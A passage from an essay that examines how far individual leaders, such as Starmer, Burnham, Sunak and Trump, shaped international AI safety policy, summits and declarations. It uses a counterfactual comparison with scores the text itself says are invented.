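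But the leaders were also reacting to each other. Byman and Pollack, who argue for studying individuals in international relations, point out that leaders shape the behaviour of other countries as well as their own. Britain stayed out of the Norwegian and Finnish declaration at least partly because its government feared alienating Trump's White House. Under a different American president, Britain's dependence on American models might have been a reason to sign, so some of what looks like British national interest is an effect of Trump.

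The American national interest doesn't determine a single policy. Most Americans polled and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted stricter rules than Trump did, though they had all seen the same events.

### Starmer and Burnham

The change from Starmer to Burnham in July 2026 is the closest thing to a controlled test of the leader's effect. Both led Labour governments with the same Commons majority, the same testing institute and the same need for American models, and they made their statements only months apart.

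On 8 June, *‘Innovation is in this country's DNA’* (Moore, 2026) reported Starmer as saying that Britain was "on the precipice of something truly extraordinary" with AI. Starmer also urged technology companies to do more to keep people safe. By 30 November, Burnham was warning MPs about a dangerous tipping point and asking for urgent international agreement.

To see how much of the difference is due to Burnham, one would need to know what each man would have done in the other's circumstances. The table gives each man an invented score from 0 to 10 for how hard he pushed for international safety rules.

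| Prime minister | Circumstances of June 2026 | Circumstances of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starmer | 3 | Unknown |
| Burnham | Unknown | 8 |

The total change is 5 points. If Starmer would have reached 6 by November, circumstances account for 3 of those points and Burnham for 2. If Starmer would have reached only 4, circumstances account for 1 and Burnham for 4.

There is some evidence about both unknowns. Burnham came to AI late, so in June he would probably have scored about as low as Starmer. In April, Starmer's government was already planning to work with other middle powers on AI security, and he would have heard the same warnings in the autumn. The Straits Times reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and that in late November the Bank of England warned of risks from frontier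 models. Both would presumably have issued these warnings whoever was prime minister.

Circumstances probably explain most of why AI safety became a British priority. Burnham's own contribution is easier to see in how Britain pursued it, because he chose to act as a broker and to seek one compact that included the United States. Starmer might have stuck with quieter cooperation between testers. But circumstances partly determined Burnham's choice too, since Britain was going to chair the G20 whoever was prime minister.

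The comparison is still imperfect. Unlike the countries in Jones and Olken's study, Labour did not get its new leader by accident, and a party that changes its leader usually wants something to be different. Burnham had a reason to distinguish himself from Starmer, while Starmer would have had to explain a turn away from two years of optimism about growth. Starmer was speaking at London Tech Week, where prime ministers tend to be cheerful, whereas Burnham was answering questions from a parliamentary committee a few days after a cyberattack on a ministry.

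### Talks, subjects, signatures and delivery

A leader has more effect on whether talks happen when none are already scheduled. Sunak's summit is the clearest example, because no other country was competing to hold one. The G7 and the G20 meet regardless of who is in office. Talks between the United States and China seem to need two willing presidents, but Biden and Trump were both willing, so the importance of the two countries probably matters more than which of them was president.

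The evidence that leaders affect the outcome is strongest for the choice of subject. In little more than two years, the AI summits moved from catastrophic risk to investment and then to access, and a new host chose the subject each time. Governments' worries were also changing, and perhaps another French president would have wanted to attract data centres too. But many of the governments involved had already accepted the warning issued at Bletchley, so their interests can't have required them to drop it.

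Leaders and their parties affect what a country signs, but only within narrow limits. A change of administration is probably why the United States did not sign the Paris summit declaration. But Sunak, Biden, Macron, Modi, Trump and Xi wanted very different things, and none of them concluded an international agreement that limits frontier models. Their countries' interests, the influence of AI companies and the difficulty of checking compliance explain this better than the leaders' personalities do.

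Leaders have the least visible effect on whether governments carry out what they promised, at least when a promise already has staff and money behind it. The British institute and the scientific report continued after Sunak left office, and South Korea passed its AI law while Yoon was suspended. Leaders can stop something more easily. Trump revoked Biden's order with a signature, and the Seoul promise on risk thresholds faded after the next host chose not to pursue it. There is little evidence on delivery, however, because the texts contain few promises that could be broken.
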